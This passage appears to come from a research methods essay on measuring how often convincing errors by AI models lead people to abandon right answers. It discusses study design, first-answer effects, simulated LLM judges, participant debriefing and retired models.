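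That second study needs many questions as well as many judges. If switch rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points and the researchers sample 20 errors from each model, that sampling alone creates a margin of error of about 9 points in the difference between the models' rates, however many judges take part. With 60 errors from each model, the margin falls to about 5 points. Using the same questions for both models largely avoids this problem because an unusually tempting question raises both models' rates.

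Existing experiments do not rank models in this way. Separate studies tested Claude's and DeepSeek's arguments on partly different questions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that participants were not randomly assigned to one model or the other.

### Whether asking for a first answer changes the result

Most people ask a chatbot before they have settled on an answer. The judges in this design commit to an answer first, which could make them harder to mislead. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these arrangements AI-first and human-first, and lists human-first as a "cognitive forcing" technique, meaning one used to make people think before they accept a recommendation. If answering first protects people from errors, this design will underestimate the harm those errors do in ordinary use.

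*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool that marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven saw the marks from the start, and eight had to record their own diagnoses before seeing them.

When the AI had marked a finding, radiologists who saw the marks from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold for marking gives a better estimate of the mark's own influence, because these findings should otherwise be much alike. Being just above the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 points in the human-first group, so by this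 estimate, answering first cut the mark's influence by more than half.

It is less certain whether diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer protected radiologists from the AI's errors in particular. On findings where experts usually agree, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the human-first group was right 66% of the time. With so few participants, that difference could easily be chance. The human-first group revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which it disagreed with the AI, far less than people usually do after talking to a chatbot. Professionals reading X-rays in their own field may be hard to persuade when the AI gives no explanation.

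Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. According to the summary by Fogliato and colleagues, one found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered before seeing it, another found that answering first slightly improved predictions, and a third found no difference.

Answering first may also stop protecting people when the AI responds to what they said. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants made a decision and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation without deciding first. Users often tell chatbots what they think, and the chatbots can respond to it. A saved reply can't be adapted to the judge's answer, so answering first may protect judges more in the design above than in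 a live conversation.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people writing an essay could use a language model. With enough time, those who worked alone first and got the model late did best. Under time pressure, those who had it from the start did better. An experiment that gives judges plenty of time for a first answer may therefore overstate how much answering first protects people in a hurry.

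Researchers can address this problem by adding a fifth group of 135 judges who see model A's wrong replies to some contested questions before giving any answer. Dropping the first answer for every judge would not solve it, because researchers could no longer see who had been right before seeing the advice.

Suppose people without advice get half of those questions right and the fifth group gets a quarter right. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, then it made the group lose half of its right answers. If the ordinary group abandons only 35% of its right answers, after subtracting the rate at which people do so without advice, then answering first reduced the effect by 15 percentage points. The fifth group's figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 5 for the ordinary group, because many of its judges would have been wrong anyway. It would still show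 whether the main result is far too low.

Tasks without fixed options may not allow a first answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. The second of its two studies randomly assigned 300 participants to receive a plan from ChatGPT while they worked or to work without one. The researchers removed one key step from each AI plan and measured reliance by how closely participants' text resembled the AI's. People who chose to get or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A switch rate cannot capture this kind of omission because there is no wrong option for the person to choose.

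### AI models as stand-in judges

Recruiting 545 people for every pair of models is slow, and simulated judges would cost almost nothing. A language model could play the judge by answering each question, reading the wrong reply and answering again. The results would be useful only if simulated judges were persuaded by the same errors as people are.

Language models change their answers after advice, but they don't weigh it the way people do. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told them what another model had supposedly answered. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. It also gave opposing advice more weight than the advisor's stated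 accuracy justified, whereas people usually give advice too little. A researcher using this model as a simulated judge could therefore more than double its switch rate by hiding its first answer.

The advisor's label also has a large effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of nine others. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it on 36.5% of reading questions if the nine were labeled "experts" and 16.0% if they were labeled as other language models. The gap was similar for reasoning and moral questions. People do not clearly discount AI advice in this way, and in several experiments they gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, found that explanations swayed models such as Llama 2 regardless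 of the explanations' quality, but those models are long out of date.

Two studies have checked simulated judgments directly against human ones. One of them, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say publicly when a reply has changed it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. They got 41–46% of the judgments wrong, while random guessing would get 50% wrong. The models agreed with each other much more than with the humans, so averaging several of them would not help much. Assertive wording was linked to success with people but not with the models, so a simulated judge might miss what makes a confident error convincing.

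In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each of 391 British participants with an LLM-simulated copy. Participants gave their opinion on three topics, read three comments on each and gave their opinion again. When the copies received the person's real first opinion, five of the six models did not consistently err in one direction. The copies could not produce realistic first opinions, even when told the person's age, personality and other details. They also changed their minds more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

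The models failed to predict which comments people found convincing, which is the most damaging result for this purpose. Comparing two AI models requires knowing whose errors are more convincing, so a simulated judge that gets the average shift right could still rank the two wrongly. Both studies concerned opinions. Models may be better at predicting how people respond to factual errors, but that needs to be tested.

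*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) tabulates the ways researchers have checked simulated participants, which range from comparing averages on personality questionnaires to measuring how closely model-written text resembles human text. This evaluation needs a narrower check of whether simulated judges rank a set of wrong replies in the same order as people do. Jones and colleagues have released their transcripts and data, so a researcher could start by testing simulated judges on arguments whose effect on real people is already known. Until a simulation passes that kind of test, it is best used to prepare the study, for instance by finding ambiguous questions or replies that contradict themselves.

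### Deception and debriefing

Even an evaluation that uses natural errors misleads its judges, because the researchers know which replies are wrong and do not say so until the end. They can do this without lying, for example by describing an assistant that gives 15 right replies in 20 as "right most of the time, but not always."

Assigning falsehoods to the advisor requires more deception, because judges do not know that it has been instructed to mislead them. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. A warning like that probably makes people more suspicious than ordinary users, which would lower the switch rate. The comparison between models should still be fair if every group gets the same warning.

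Hiding from participants that the advisor is an AI has very little benefit. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, everyone who talked to the model realized it was an AI, while only 64% of those advised by a person believed they were talking to a person. Telling participants the truth is simpler and closer to how people use chatbots.

Afterwards, Jones and colleagues explained what the advisor had been told to do and gave judges every question with its correct answer. Someone who has just read a convincing argument for a wrong answer may need more than the correct one, so the debriefing should also explain where the argument failed. Researchers could then ask the five misleading questions a third time. If many judges still give the assistant's wrong answer, the debriefing has not worked, and researchers should pause the study until they fix it. The exit page should also include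 the corrections for people who leave partway through.

A study of the general public should leave out questions where holding a false belief for even half an hour is too risky, such as how much of a medicine is safe to take. Unfortunately, errors on these questions are also the ones developers most need to know about. Doctors or pharmacists could answer them instead, with a correction after every question, but professionals will resist mistakes that would fool a patient, and immediate feedback would change how they treat the next reply.

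### When the models are retired

OpenAI has since deprecated GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first three experiments, so other researchers may not be able to repeat those conversations. A model may also change while keeping the same name. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of language models acting as jurors, warns that differences between models may shift as companies update their training data and safety policies.

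Saved replies can still be used after the models that wrote them are no longer available. If the researchers publish the questions, every reply, the exact model version and the instructions, another team can show the same errors to new judges years later. Researchers cannot repeat live conversations this way, which is another reason to base the main comparison on saved replies.

Old replies also help researchers separate changes in models from changes in people. Suppose judges give up 40% of their right answers after reading model A's errors this year. A year later, a new group of judges gives up 35% after reading errors from a new model, C, but some of them also see A's old replies and give up only 30% after reading those. People have then become more careful, and C's errors are more persuasive than A's. Without the old replies, the fall from 40% to 35% would look like an improvement in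 the models.
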